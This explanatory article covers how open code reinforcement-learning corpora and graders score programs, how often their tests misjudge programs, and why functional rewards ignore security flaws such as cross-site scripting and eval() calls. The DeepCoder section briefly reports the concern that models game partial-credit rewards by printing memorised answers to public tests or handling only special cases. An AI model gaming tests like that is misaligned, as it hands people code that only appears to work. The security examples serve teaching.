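# What open code reinforcement-learning datasets and environments check, and whether a security reward can act on them

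## How a coding task is turned into a reward

In reinforcement learning on code, a language model writes programs, a computer runs them, and the outcome determines how the model is updated. This usually happens late in training, after the model has learned to write code by predicting text. A set of tests can check the programs, so no person has to judge them. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of language models for code, describes this approach under its common name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a fixed external check produces the reward, typically a pass or fail.

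The tasks and their checks come in collections, or corpora. Many are open, so anyone may download and train on them. Some contain problems from programming contests, and others contain real software projects with a bug to fix. The model learns only from what the check measures, so the check matters at least as much as the task. A developer who wants programs to be secure as well as working can add a security reward, a part of the reward that depends on whether the program is free of security flaws. This part can have an effect only if the corpus contains tasks in which such flaws could occur.

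### The training loop

Each training round starts with a task, such as "read some integers and print the largest". The model writes several programs for the task, which differ because the model picks its words partly at random. These programs form a rollout group. Code called a grader runs each program and turns the outcome into a reward, which is the program's score. The training algorithm then compares the scores within the group and makes the model more likely to write the higher-scoring programs and less likely to write the lower-scoring ones.

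Scores are compared only within a group, so a group with identical scores provides no training signal. Tasks that are too hard or too easy for the model tend to produce such groups. Barber and Denain interviewed people at AI labs and at the start-ups that build training tasks. Several interviewees wanted a model to succeed on a new task at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time, and one said that at around 70 per cent it may be time to replace the task with something harder.

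Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* is a complete public example. The company trained the open model Qwen3-14B on 24,000 contest problems, having it write eight programs for each. A program received a reward of 1 if it passed every test for its problem, often hundreds of them. It received −1 if it printed a wrong answer, ran for more than 15 seconds or used more than 4 gigabytes of memory on any test. The company discarded any group of eight that all passed or all failed. The starting model already solved around 10,000 of the problems every time, so those added nothing to its training. After four days of training, the model's accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a test of contest programming, had risen from 60.79 to 67.87 per cent.

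The reward here measures only correct answers, time and memory, so a program can receive a reward of 1 even if it is unreadable or dangerous.

The same loop can be used outside contests, and even outside coding. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team's report on six fully open models, describes it for web search, office work and the use of software tools.

### Four parts that decide what the check covers

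Four parts of a corpus settle what a reward means:

- the task text, which the model reads;
- the tests, each of them an input with its expected output, or an assertion that must hold;
- the grader code, which runs the program, compares results and computes the score;
- the sandbox, the closed-off environment in which the program runs, with its installed software and its limits on time and memory.

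Papers divide a coding task into parts differently. *CodeMidas* (2026), which builds training tasks from existing source code, divides a task into a statement, a development environment and a hidden verifier that includes both the tests and the grader code. Separating tests from grader code is useful because they often come from different sources. For example, Nous Research used the same problems as an earlier model, DeepCoder, but adapted its grader from two other projects. Two teams can therefore train on the same dataset but reward different things, and someone who reads only the dataset's description will not notice.

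The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prints a grader of about twenty lines. The grader writes the model's program and the tests into a temporary folder, starts the Python test runner with a three-second limit, and returns 1.0 if the runner reports success and 0.0 otherwise. The training algorithm receives only that number. The book warns that a serious system needs a hardened sandbox without network access. The sandbox protects the training machine from the program, but does not affect whether the program would be safe for the people who later use it.

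The task "Read integers from one line and print the largest" shows how the parts work together. Suppose the model writes three programs for it. The first calls Python's built-in `max` function. The second loops through the numbers and remembers the largest so far, but it wrongly starts from zero, so it prints 0 when all the numbers are negative. The third uses NumPy, a numerical library, and prints `7.0` where the others print `7`. Initially, there is one test (`3 7 2` must give `7`), the grader compares answers as numbers, and the sandbox has NumPy installed.

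| What changes | Built-in maximum | Start from zero | NumPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tests: add `-4 -9 -6`, which must give `-4` | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Grader: compare the printed text exactly | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sandbox: leave NumPy out | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Without any changes, all three programs get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the task. Adding one test makes the rewards differ, and training then discourages starting from zero. The other two changes also make the rewards differ, but they teach the model to avoid NumPy, which nobody intended. The scoring rule also matters, because a grader that scored programs by the share of tests passed would give the start-from-zero program half a point on the two tests.

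Changing the task text affects which programs the model writes and whether a verdict is fair, but it doesn't change any number in the table, because this grader never reads the text. If the text leaves out "from one line", some programs will read one number per line, crash on `3 7 2` and earn 0 although they fit the description. If the text says that no number is negative, the start-from-zero program is correct, and the extra test rejects it, which is a false negative. A false positive is a wrong program that the tests accept, such as the start-from-zero program under the original text and single test.

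Such faults are common in real datasets. *Code-R1*, a 2025 project by Jiawei Liu and Lingming Zhang, lists three sources of misleading rewards: wrong tests, prompts that nobody could solve (because an image is missing, for example) and a sandbox that does not match the one the tests assume. Luo, Tan and colleagues, who trained DeepCoder, found missing or flawed tests in several popular datasets and kept only problems whose official solution passes all the tests. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes a model trained partly on open environments such as SWE-Gym, still reports problems with nearly all of those used, including incomplete task descriptions and missing reference solutions.

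### Training by reward and training by imitation

A distillation corpus can look much like a reinforcement-learning dataset, but it is used differently. It contains solutions written by a strong model, often with the reasoning that led to them, and another model is trained to imitate them. OpenCodeReasoning is an example. Imitation does not need a grader during training. If anyone ran the solutions, they did so beforehand to decide which to keep. The student model learns to copy whatever the kept solutions contain, including bad coding practices. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own programs and a grader checks them throughout training.

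Barber and Denain give a practical reason for choosing between imitation and reinforcement learning. Imitation needs one good solution per task, while reinforcement learning needs several attempts of differing quality and a grader that ranks them reliably.

The same coding problems can be used for imitation or for reinforcement learning. According to *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications*, this is true of SYNTHETIC-1, a collection with about 144,000 coding problems and their tests, and of KodCode, a collection of machine-written problems. In *SecPI*, Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026) used KodCode for imitation. They had DeepSeek R1 solve 1,327 selected tasks and trained other models on the results. A single model can also be trained with both methods. DeepCoder, for example, was made by applying reinforcement learning to a model that had already learned by imitating DeepSeek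 R1. The name of a problem set therefore does not show what was checked, because that depends on how the trainers used it.

### Working programs and safe programs

Tests measure functional correctness, meaning whether the program does what the task asks, but only on the tested inputs. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) prefer to call a program that passes its tests "functionally plausible", because no test suite can show that a program is right on every input.

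Security is a separate property that concerns what happens when someone deliberately supplies input to cause damage. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) describes security in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability under attack, which roughly mean that secrets stay secret, data stays unaltered and the program keeps running. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), maintained by the American organisation MITRE, is the standard catalogue of mistakes that lead to security problems, and it assigns a number to each type of weakness.

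Number 79 is cross-site scripting, and a greeting is enough to show it. One of the tasks that Wang and colleagues discuss calls for a function that takes a username and returns a welcome message for display on a web page. In Python it could look like this:

```python
def welcome(username):
    return f"Welcome, {username}!"
```

Given `Ana`, it returns `Welcome, Ana!`, which is correct. Given `<script>alert(1)</script>`, it returns that text unchanged, and a browser that receives it as part of a page will run it as a script. MITRE's *CWE-79* describes an attack on a page with the same flaw. The attacker builds a link to the genuine site with the harmful text in place of the username and e-mails it to a victim. When the victim clicks the link, the site puts the text into its page, and the victim sees a login box at an address they trust. The box sends their password to the attacker.

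The repair is to convert the characters that have a special meaning in web pages into harmless codes:

```python
from html import escape

def welcome(username):
    return f"Welcome, {escape(username)}!"
```

Both versions pass a test that calls the function with `Ana`, so training on that test does not reward the safe version over the unsafe one. With `O'Brien`, `escape` turns the apostrophe into a code that a browser displays as an apostrophe, so a test that compares the raw text would fail the safe version and pass the unsafe one. In a similar greeting task in *DeepGuard* (2026), a model escaped the username properly but still failed because the test required paragraph tags around the message.

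Wang and colleagues found that the model QwQ 32B wrote the unsafe greeting and never mentioned web pages in its reasoning. When they prompted it to write secure code, it removed stray spaces from the username, which does not prevent the attack.

Newer models do better, but unevenly. Santos de Moura and colleagues ran 32 models on CWEval, a set of 119 tasks that each have one check for function and another that feeds the program an attack. On cross-site scripting, OpenAI's newest flagship in the study produced no working program that failed the attack check, while the Qwen models stayed at the maximum rate of such failures. Across all the weaknesses in CWEval, between 13 and 28 per cent of the programs from the newest flagship models worked but were insecure, depending on the model. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports that, for four open models on the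 same tasks, 29.2 per cent of the working programs failed the attack check. These results show how often insecure programs can pass a functional test when the task involves a risky operation. They are not rates for programs in general, because the tasks were chosen for that risk.

Functional tests can miss security flaws even when they are thorough by ordinary standards. *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026) describes three programs by the model Kimi-2.6 that reassemble fragmented network messages. All three passed the full public test suite, but attacks against them succeeded in 8 of 9, 8 of 9 and 6 of 7 conclusive attempts. The programs never checked for overlapping fragments, although the model's instructions contained a rule about them, and the public tests rewarded correct reassembly but not refusal. Sometimes security is left out of the functional tests deliberately. The prompt that *SecureForge*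 (2026) uses to generate its functional tests explicitly forbids testing for vulnerabilities, because a separate tool looks for those.

### Questions to put to a corpus

The answers to the following questions are usually spread across the dataset, the grader's source code and the sandbox settings.

1. What does the grader run? It may be a whole program, a single function, or the test suite of an entire software project. In a distillation corpus it may be nothing at all.
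2. On which inputs? For the greeting, everything depends on whether any test contains a username with a `<` in it.
3. What does the grader compare? Printed text, returned values, files left behind and the exit status of a test runner can each lead to a different verdict on the same program.
4. What does nobody look at? NousCoder's reward covers answers, time and memory. Any other property of the program is free to drift in training.
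5. Could the program harm anyone if it were flawed? The greeting could, because a stranger can choose the username and someone else's browser receives the page. With the largest-number program it is hard to name a victim: whoever types in the numbers is also the one who reads the answer.

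## What the graders of contest corpora check

The graders of contest corpora imitate the servers that judge programming competitions. A competitor writes a program to solve a problem and submits it, and the server runs it on tests that competitors cannot see. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical problem as having a background story that usually doesn't matter, a description of the answer, the exact format of the input and output, and at least one example. The server reports whether the program passed every test, but not always why it failed.

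Most contest programs read text from standard input (stdin) and print their answer to standard output (stdout). A stdin/stdout judge is a grader that supplies the input and compares the printed answer with the expected one.

### From a model's answer to a reward

The AlphaCode paper prints a problem named Backspace, from the contest site Codeforces. The input contains pairs of words, *s* and *t*. Someone types *s* letter by letter, but in place of any letter may press Backspace, which deletes the last letter still on the screen. For each pair, the program must print `YES` if the typist can end up with *t*, and `NO` otherwise. For example, `ababa` can become `ba` but not `bb`.

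A stdin/stdout judge turns a model's answer to this problem into a reward in six steps.

1. It extracts the program. Models usually surround their code with explanation, so the grader looks for a marked code block. An answer without one normally counts as a failure.
2. It starts the program as a separate process in the sandbox. Nous Research starts one container, a small isolated environment, for each program.
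3. It feeds the first test's input to the program. For Backspace this is the number of pairs, followed by the words, one per line.
4. It stops the program if it exceeds the limit on time or memory.
5. It compares the printed text with the expected text.
6. It repeats this for the other tests and combines the results into one number.

Graders differ at every step. For extraction, *CODESCALER* (Zhu, Zhou et al., 2026) accepts only answers with a single code block and checks the block's syntax before scoring it. It needs these checks because a second model scores the programs without running them and may give a high score to code that looks plausible but cannot run. A judge that runs the program catches syntax errors without a separate check.

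The limits in training are often looser than in the contest. For the problem Backspace, Codeforces allows 2 seconds and 256 megabytes, while NousCoder allows 15 seconds and 4 gigabytes. A correct program that takes ten seconds would fail the contest but earn a full reward. Some slack is reasonable because Nous Research asks for Python, and Li, Choi and colleagues note that some hard problems can only be solved in faster languages such as C++.

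Time limits also make the verdict depend on the machine. Liu and Zhang, who built Code-R1, trace some misleading rewards to graders that hit timeouts or operating-system limits while running many programs at once. They found Docker containers reliable but slow, at about 20 programs per second on 192 processor cores, and chose a lighter Linux sandbox called firejail. AReaL, an open training system from inclusionAI, adds a limit on the total time for all tests. Its code can't easily get the number of tests at that point, so it assumes 21, which a comment describes as "the average number of tests" in a test split. The older corpus APPS averages 21.2 tests per problem in its test split, so inclusionAI probably took this part from an APPS grader.

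Graders commonly compare output in one of three ways. An exact comparison requires every character to match. A token comparison splits the text at spaces and line breaks, so extra whitespace doesn't affect the result. The third way is to run a checker, a small program that decides whether the output is valid, which is necessary when a problem has several right answers. Backspace is a simple example of such a problem, because its statement accepts `YES`, `yes` and `Yes` alike. A problem that asks for any shortest route through a maze is harder to grade, because the expected text contains only one of the possible routes.

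Contest sites often keep their checkers private, so open corpora mostly have to rely on stored outputs. AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, now offers to license its full test sets and checkers to AI developers.

### Five programs for one problem

The following program solves Backspace by comparing the two words from the end. Where the letters differ, the typist must press Backspace, which also removes the preceding letter, so the program skips two letters.

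```python
def can_type(s, t):
    i, j = len(s) - 1, len(t) - 1
    while i >= 0 and j >= 0:
        if s[i] == t[j]:
            i, j = i - 1, j - 1
        else:
            i -= 2
    return j < 0

for _ in range(int(input())):
    s, t = input(), input()
    print("YES" if can_type(s, t) else "NO")
```

Suppose a model writes this program and four others:

- a slow one that tries every combination of typing and Backspace;
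- one that uses the right method but prints `Answer: YES`;
- one that uses the right method but prints `yes`;
- a wrong one that only checks whether *s* ends with *t*.

The grader has three tests and compares the output text exactly. The first test is the four-pair example from the problem statement. The second has the pair `abc` and `a`, which must give `YES`, because typing `a` and `b` and then pressing Backspace instead of `c` leaves `a`. The third has a word of 100,000 `a`s and the word `b`, which must give `NO`.

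| Program | Example | `abc`, `a` | 100,000 letters | Reward if all tests must pass | Reward by share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | pass | pass | pass | 1 | 1 |
| Slow | pass | pass | timeout | 0 | 0.67 |
| Prints `Answer: YES` | fail | fail | fail | 0 | 0 |
| Prints `yes` | fail | fail | fail | 0 | 0 |
| Checks only the ending | pass | fail | pass | 0 | 0.67 |

The program that prints `yes` is correct according to the problem statement, so its 0 is a false negative. A checker that ignores case would give it 1. The program that checks only the ending passes the whole example from the statement, so a competitor who tried only that example would not notice the mistake.

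The rewards in the last two columns affect training quite differently. Nous Research computes the adjustment for each program as its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training favours programs with a positive adjustment. If all tests must pass, the correct program gets +2 and each of the others gets −0.5. If the reward is the share of tests passed, the average is 0.47 and the standard deviation 0.4. The correct program then gets +1.33, but the slow program and the one that checks only the ending both get +0.5. Training would make these two more likely, even though each fails some tests, because they score above the group's average.

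Counting a failure as 0, as in the table, or as −1, as in NousCoder, gives the same adjustments, because the formula subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. A strict reward conveys little about why a program failed, since all four failures get −0.5 whether the program was slow, wrong or merely printed an extra word. NousCoder makes one exception by setting the adjustment to zero when an answer reaches the length limit, so the model is not penalised for thinking at length.

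### Problems that ask for a function

Some contest problems require a function instead of a whole program. LeetCode, a site for practising interview questions, is the best-known source. Each problem comes with starter code, such as `def can_type(s, t):`, and the model fills in the rest. The grader loads the model's code, calls the function with the test's arguments and compares the returned value with the expected one. For the second test above, it would call `can_type("abc", "a")` and expect `True`.

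This removes the code that reads and prints text, and with it most formatting mistakes. A program can still fail for similar reasons, such as returning the text `"YES"` where the test expects `True`, or giving the function a different name.

*Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart et al., 2021) already supported both formats. Its prompts end with an instruction to use either the "Call-Based Format" or the "Standard Input Format". A grader for a mixed corpus needs a procedure for each format and has to choose between them for each problem.

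### What the corpora store

APPS, the oldest of the four main corpora, has 10,000 problems from sites such as Codeforces, Codewars and Kattis. Each row has a problem statement, a difficulty level and, where the problem asks for a function, starter code. The corpus also includes 131,777 tests and 232,421 human-written solutions for checking programs. Hendrycks and colleagues designed it mainly to measure models, and they report the average share of tests passed and the share of problems on which every test passed. The difference can be large. GPT-Neo, an early open model, passed 14.7 per cent of the tests on introductory problems but fully solved only 3.9 per cent of the problems.

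CodeContests, which Li, Choi and colleagues released with AlphaCode, has 13,610 problems. Its rows contain the example tests from the problem statement, hidden tests and generated tests. Future AGI's *What Is the CodeContests Coding Benchmark?* also lists time and memory limits and a difficulty rating. Unlike APPS, CodeContests has solutions in many languages and includes wrong ones. The wrong solutions are useful for auditing the tests, because good tests should reject them.

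*TACO* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2023) contains 26,443 problems, of which 29.5 per cent were newly collected from contest sites. The rest were already in APPS, CodeContests or both. Training problems have 51.6 tests on average, and test-set problems have 202.3. The dataset also includes Python solutions and labels for the algorithms involved, such as sorting or dynamic programming.

Some TACO rows include time and memory limits, which Li, Fu and colleagues collected from CodeChef and Codeforces but not from HackerRank. They also recorded the number of images in each problem statement on the sites they visited. A trainer can use this number to remove problems that a text-only model cannot read, one of the faults Liu and Zhang warn about.

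The coding part of SYNTHETIC-1, from the company Prime Intellect, is more than five times as large as TACO. Each coding row has a prompt, a reference solution and a verification field that contains the tests. Many of the problems come from the three corpora above, so adding the sizes of the four corpora would count some problems more than once. A fault in an old APPS problem can also reappear in two or three of the others.

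### The DeepCoder data

Luo, Tan and colleagues assembled the data for DeepCoder from such sources in 2025. Agentica, the open-source project that released the model with the company Together AI, puts the total at about 24,000 problems with tests. The Decoder's *DeepCoder 14B matches OpenAI's o3 mini performance with a smaller footprint* lists 7,500 problems from TACO Verified, a checked part of TACO, 16,000 from SYNTHETIC-1 and 600 from LiveCodeBench. The LiveCodeBench problems date from May 2023 to July 2024, and later ones were used to test the finished model.

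Luo and colleagues first tried APPS, TACO, CodeContests, KodCode and LeetCode, and found KodCode and LeetCode too easy for their model. They kept a problem only if it had at least five tests, an official solution passed all of them, it was not a duplicate, and it did not appear in the LiveCodeBench test set.

Requiring the official solution to pass shows that the tests accept one correct program, but not that they accept every correct program or reject incorrect ones. Backspace would satisfy this requirement with an official solution that prints `YES`, even though an exact comparison rejects an equally correct program that prints `yes`. How often such errors occur depends largely on where the tests came from.

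The grader runs only the 15 most challenging tests for each problem, judged by input length, and a program must pass them all within 6 to 12 seconds to earn a reward, according to *Open, Compact Code Generator*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. *DeepCoder-14B* (Bansal, 2025) gives the reward as 1 for passing all of these tests and 0 for failing any of them or breaking the required answer format.

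Running 15 tests instead of hundreds saves a lot of computing, and long inputs often expose slow programs. But long inputs are not always difficult. In the Backspace example, a grader that kept only the longest test would give a reward of 1 to the program that checks only the ending. Nous Research ran every test. It also tried running the three to five longest tests first, to stop early if one failed, but it abandoned the version that used a separate container for each test because of the cost.

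Luo and colleagues gave no partial credit because they expected the model to exploit it. VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model* gives printing memorised answers to the public tests and handling simple special cases without solving the problem as two examples of what they wanted to prevent. The adjustments in the Backspace example show a third problem, which is that a half-right program can score above its group's average even without any exploitation.

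The experimental evidence is less clear. Zhu and colleagues trained two scoring models on programs written for the DeepCoder problems. For one, a program counted as good only if it passed every test, and for the other, if it passed more than 70 per cent of them. They then used each scoring model to train Qwen3-8B-Base. The strict version led to a slightly higher average over four benchmarks, 38.56 against 37.94 per cent, but the looser version did better on CodeContests and Codeforces, and did worse mainly on MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks. This is weak evidence against partial credit, and it concerns the labels for a scoring model, not rewards given directly for each test.

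### Later use of the same problems

The DeepCoder data is still in use in 2026. Zhu and colleagues chose it as their source of reliable problems and compared it with two larger collections of machine-written problems, rStarCoder and KodCode. Training with ordinary rewards from tests raised Qwen3-8B-Base's average score from 24.96 per cent to 37.01 with the DeepCoder data, 35.43 with rStarCoder and 33.54 with KodCode. For Qwen3-14B-Base, the DeepCoder data led the other two by only 0.7 and 1.4 points.

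Thinking Machines Lab's *Replicating DeepCoder with Tinker* provides a recipe for a similar setup on Tinker, the company's training service. It trains Qwen3.5-4B with eight programs per problem and 128 problems at a time. After 190 steps, the model's accuracy on a recent part of LiveCodeBench rises from 23.6 to 52.4 per cent. Users can choose between two sandboxes, one on their own machine and one in the cloud, so people who follow the same recipe may have slightly different graders.

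Contest problems are reused partly because they are scarce. Nous Research estimates that the 24,000 problems are a significant part of all contest problems readily available in a standard format with tests. OpenCodeReasoning uses many of the same problems for imitation learning.

In Code-R1, Liu and Zhang trained a general 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a smaller selection of problems. They used 2,000 from LeetCode, whose tests they considered generally reliable, and 10,000 that they had filtered from TACO's 26,000. Training on the LeetCode problems alone raised the model's average on three benchmarks from 57.1 to 61.2 per cent, and training on all 12,000 raised it to 62.5. Eurus-2-7B-PRIME, which others had trained on more problems without such filtering, averaged 39.9. Liu and Zhang credit their checked data and sandbox for the difference, but Eurus started from a model specialised in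 mathematics, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering.

The table summarises the corpora and the two published graders for the DeepCoder data. For the first four corpora, it gives the scoring rule that their creators used to evaluate models, if they set one, but a trainer can replace that rule.

| Corpus or grader | Problems | Input and comparison | Limits | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
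| APPS | 10,000 | Standard input or function call; printed text or returned value | Left to the grader | Share of tests, and all tests |
| CodeContests | 13,610 | Standard input; printed text | Stored with the problem | All tests |
| TACO | 26,443 | Standard input or function call; printed text or returned value | Stored for some problems | All tests |
| SYNTHETIC-1 (coding part) | about 144,000 | Standard input or function call; printed text or returned value | Left to the grader | Left to the trainer |
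| DeepCoder | about 24,000 | As in its sources | 6 to 12 seconds | 1 if the 15 longest tests pass, otherwise 0 |
| NousCoder | the same 24,000 | As in its sources | 15 seconds, 4 gigabytes | 1 if all tests pass, otherwise −1 |

### Properties that never reach the reward

None of the scoring rules in the table depends on how a program is written.

For example, Hendrycks and colleagues let solutions run arbitrary Python, including imports of common libraries, because the contest sites do. A program can lose its reward if a module is missing, as with NumPy earlier, but the grader doesn't check whether the program needs an import or whether the import is safe.

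Readability has no effect either. AlphaCode's published solution to Backspace uses the name `t` for the number of pairs and then, inside the loop, for the second word of each pair. The program works because Python reads the number only once, at the start of the loop, but a reviewer at a software company would probably ask for a different name. Li, Fu and colleagues removed the comments from TACO's stored solutions because they considered them noise.

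Contest tests also stay within the input format specified in the problem statement. In Backspace, every word consists of lowercase letters, and the words together have at most 200,000 letters. A program that crashes, hangs or prints nonsense on input that violates these constraints can still earn a full reward.

The same gap lets unsafe calls pass. The correct program above reads the number of pairs with `int(input())`. Some Python programmers write `eval(input())` instead, which runs the input as Python code and uses the result. Both versions turn `4` into the number 4, so both pass every test. If the first line were `__import__("os").remove("notes.txt")`, the `int` version would stop with an error, while the `eval` version would delete `notes.txt` if the sandbox allowed it. No valid Backspace test contains such a line, because the first line is always a number.

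Replacing the tests with a scoring model does not by itself make the grader distinguish secure programs from insecure ones. Zhu and colleagues warn that more capable coding models could introduce subtle security vulnerabilities, but they trained their scoring model to prefer programs that pass the tests over programs that fail them. If the `int` and `eval` versions of the Backspace program were both in its training data, both would count as good because both pass the tests.

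## Where the tests come from and how often they misjudge a program

Contest sites publish their problems, and often the competitors' programs, but keep most official tests private. Li and colleagues, who built CodeContests, noted that Codeforces shows some tests after a contest but truncates any longer than about 400 characters. Most datasets therefore include tests that their creators made themselves.

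Inputs that are too easy lead to false positives. False negatives can come from wrong expected outputs or from inputs that break the rules in the problem statement. Which error is more common depends on how the creators obtained the inputs and outputs.

### Mutated inputs

Li and colleagues made most of the tests in CodeContests by mutation, which means changing existing inputs at random. They raised or lowered integers, swapped or changed characters in text, and flipped bits in binary inputs. They then ran 30 correct solutions on each new input and kept the input only if all 30 printed the same output, which became the expected output. For each problem, they stopped at 200 new tests or ten hours of processor time.

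Random changes can break a problem's rules. The example input for Backspace starts with `4`, the number of pairs. Lowering it to `3` leaves an extra pair, which breaks the input format but rarely affects the result, because programs answer the first three pairs and stop. Raising it to `5` is worse, because programs then try to read a fifth pair that isn't there. A Python program stops with an error, but a C++ program may continue with empty or leftover text and print a fifth answer. If the 30 solutions were all in C++ and printed the same fifth answer, the test would stay in the corpus and fail every correct Python program.

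### Inputs written by a language model

For TACO, a language model wrote the test inputs directly and a reference solution supplied the outputs. The model can read the problem's rules, but its inputs may still break them. It also can't write very large inputs. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a graph with a million vertices. Small inputs rarely expose slow programs, so the typical error is a false positive, in which the tests accept a program that should fail.

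However, large inputs alone aren't enough to catch slow programs. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem in which a program must add up the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A naive program walks from each node to the root separately. It is fast enough on a large random tree, because most nodes are close to the root, but far too slow on a large tree that forms a single chain. The naive program will pass any test set that lacks such a chain.

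### Generators and validators

For CodeContests+, Wang and colleagues had a language model write a generator and a validator for each problem. The generator prints test inputs, and the validator checks whether they obey the problem's rules. The model also writes about 20 commands for the generator to produce small, large and unusual inputs. If the validator rejects an input, it reports the broken rule, and the model revises the generator. A known correct solution provides the expected outputs.

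A validator for Backspace would read the number of pairs, then check that exactly that many follow and that the words contain only lowercase letters and stay within the length limit. It would reject both mutated inputs described above.

The validator can be wrong too. Wang and colleagues test it on the example inputs from the problem statement, which shows whether it rejects valid inputs but not whether it misses a rule. Some invalid tests therefore remain and cause false negatives. Human experts also make this mistake. A problem at the 2007 world finals of the ICPC, a university programming contest, had an incorrect test.

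Wang and colleagues also provide a checker for every problem, because about a quarter of Codeforces problems accept several answers. When the check is simple, the model picks a ready-made checker. One of these ignores capitalization in `YES` and `NO`, which would remove the false negative for the Backspace program that prints `yes`.

### Tests without a trusted solution

Contest problems come with programs that the contest site has accepted. Machine-written problems have no such programs, so a model also has to supply the expected answers.

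Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) started *ACECODER* with 124,000 existing coding questions. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each question and "imagined" about 20 tests for it, including the expected results. A stronger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, then wrote a program for each question. Zeng and colleagues deleted every test that this program failed, then dropped questions with fewer than five tests left. The resulting corpus, AceCode-89K (also called AceCode-87K), has 89,422 questions and 1.39 million tests.

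This filter compares the tests with a program that may be wrong. Suppose the task is to print the largest number, and the stronger model writes the program that starts its maximum at zero. The program fails the test `-4 -9 -6`, so the filter deletes the one test that would have exposed the mistake. If both models misread a question the same way, the filter keeps a wrong test, which then rejects correct programs.

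KodCode, with 447,000 problems, has the same weakness, because a model wrote the problems, the reference solutions and the tests. rStar-Coder, with 418,000 problems, has it too. Zhu and colleagues describe the tests in both datasets as automatically generated and verified, but point out that the problems have no solution known to be correct. That makes it hard to build complete tests, especially for unusual inputs. The automatic check can show only that machine-written programs and tests agree with each other.

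### True positive and true negative rates

A test suite's true positive rate is the share of correct programs it accepts, and its true negative rate is the share of incorrect programs it rejects.

Suppose a corpus has only two tests for Backspace, the example from the problem statement and the one with 100,000 letters. Suppose also that the grader requires an exact text match. Someone runs 200 submissions, 100 known to be correct and 100 known to be wrong. Of the correct ones, 10 print `yes` and `no` in lowercase. Of the wrong ones, 20 only check whether *s* ends with *t*, and the other 80 fail the example.

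| Submissions | Accepted | Rejected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 correct | 90 | 10 | true positive rate 0.90 |
| 100 wrong | 20 | 80 | true negative rate 0.80 |

A low true positive rate is usually a sign of invalid tests or a missing checker, while a low true negative rate is a sign that the tests are too easy.

Precision is the share of accepted programs that are correct, here 90 of 110, or 82 per cent. Unlike the two rates, it depends heavily on what share of the programs were correct to begin with. If a weak model writes 10 correct programs and 190 wrong ones, and the rates stay the same, the tests accept 9 correct programs and 38 wrong ones, so only 19 per cent of the rewarded programs are correct. Tests that are adequate for a strong model can therefore be misleading for a weak one.

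### Two audits of CodeContests

Li and colleagues made an early estimate of false positives in 2022. They chose 50 problems for which one of their models had written a program that passed the tests, and checked one such program per problem by hand. With only the tests from the contest site, 62 per cent of the accepted programs were wrong. After they added the mutated tests and removed problems with too few tests, the figure fell to 4 per cent. In the same check on APPS, 60 per cent of the accepted programs were wrong.

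The 4 per cent is a share of accepted programs, so it corresponds to a precision of 96 per cent, not to a true negative rate. It leaves out programs that used a correct method but were too slow. With these included, 46 per cent of the accepted programs should have failed. The estimate comes from the validation problems, which have an average of 190 generated tests each. The training problems have an average of 79, and Li and colleagues did not remove training problems with too few tests. The examination did not cover rejected programs, so it could not reveal false negatives.

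Wang and colleagues looked for both errors. They took 10,166 problems from CodeContests and collected 1.72 million submissions by human competitors, with up to 100 correct and 100 wrong submissions per problem. They ran these submissions on the tests from CodeContests and from CodeContests+, which required more than 300 million program runs.

The tests for over 4,000 CodeContests problems reject almost every program, right or wrong, with a true positive rate of at most 0.1 and a true negative rate of at least 0.9. Wang and colleagues attribute this to invalid tests and the lack of checkers for problems with several answers. When they ran their validators on the dataset's 1.18 million generated tests, only 67.1 per cent passed.

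The high number of failures is surprising because 30 correct solutions had agreed on the output of every generated test. The failures may be partly due to the tests copied from the contest site, which this check did not cover and which store only one answer even when several are correct. The check can also miss a malformed input if all 30 solutions happen to handle it the same way.

Problems like these mostly waste compute, because every program fails in nearly every rollout group and the model learns nothing from those groups. False positives do more damage because they reward incorrect programs.

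The largest version of CodeContests+ has almost twice as many problems on which both rates are at least 0.9 as CodeContests does. Even the smallest version has over 80 per cent more such problems than CodeContests, with 25 tests per problem instead of 101, so the number of tests is a poor guide to their quality.

The effect on training was smaller than one might expect from these figures. Wang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model once with CodeContests and once with the part of CodeContests+ where both rates are at least 0.9. On LiveCodeBench, the better tests raised accuracy from 95.8 to 96.5 per cent on easy problems, from 78.6 to 81.2 on medium ones and from 32.9 to 34.0 on hard ones.

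### Tests aimed at particular mistakes

Validators reduce false negatives. To reduce false positives, later projects looked for inputs on which plausible wrong programs fail.

HardTests, the corpus that He and colleagues built, covers 26,600 problems. For each problem, GPT-4o writes ten small inputs directly and writes generators that produce the rest. Some generators produce random inputs within the allowed ranges. Where the answer falls into categories such as `YES` and `NO`, they produce inputs for each category, so that a program can't pass by always printing the same word. For the most demanding inputs, GPT-4o first describes several flawed solutions and then writes generators for cases in which they would fail or run too slowly. The expected outputs come from up to eight human-written solutions, and a problem's tests count as reliable if two solutions agree on more than 90 per cent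 of the inputs. The process costs about 23 cents per problem.

To measure the quality of the tests, He and colleagues collected programs that three models wrote for 1,253 problems. They submitted the programs for Codeforces problems to the site and ran the others on official AtCoder tests. They also used human submissions to 800 Codeforces problems. Each cell below gives precision, then the true positive rate, in per cent.

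| Programs written by | TACO tests | CodeContests tests | HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.0 / 79.0 | 51.6 / 86.0 | 79.2 / 91.7 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 / 75.4 | 84.7 / 89.0 | 93.2 / 96.5 |
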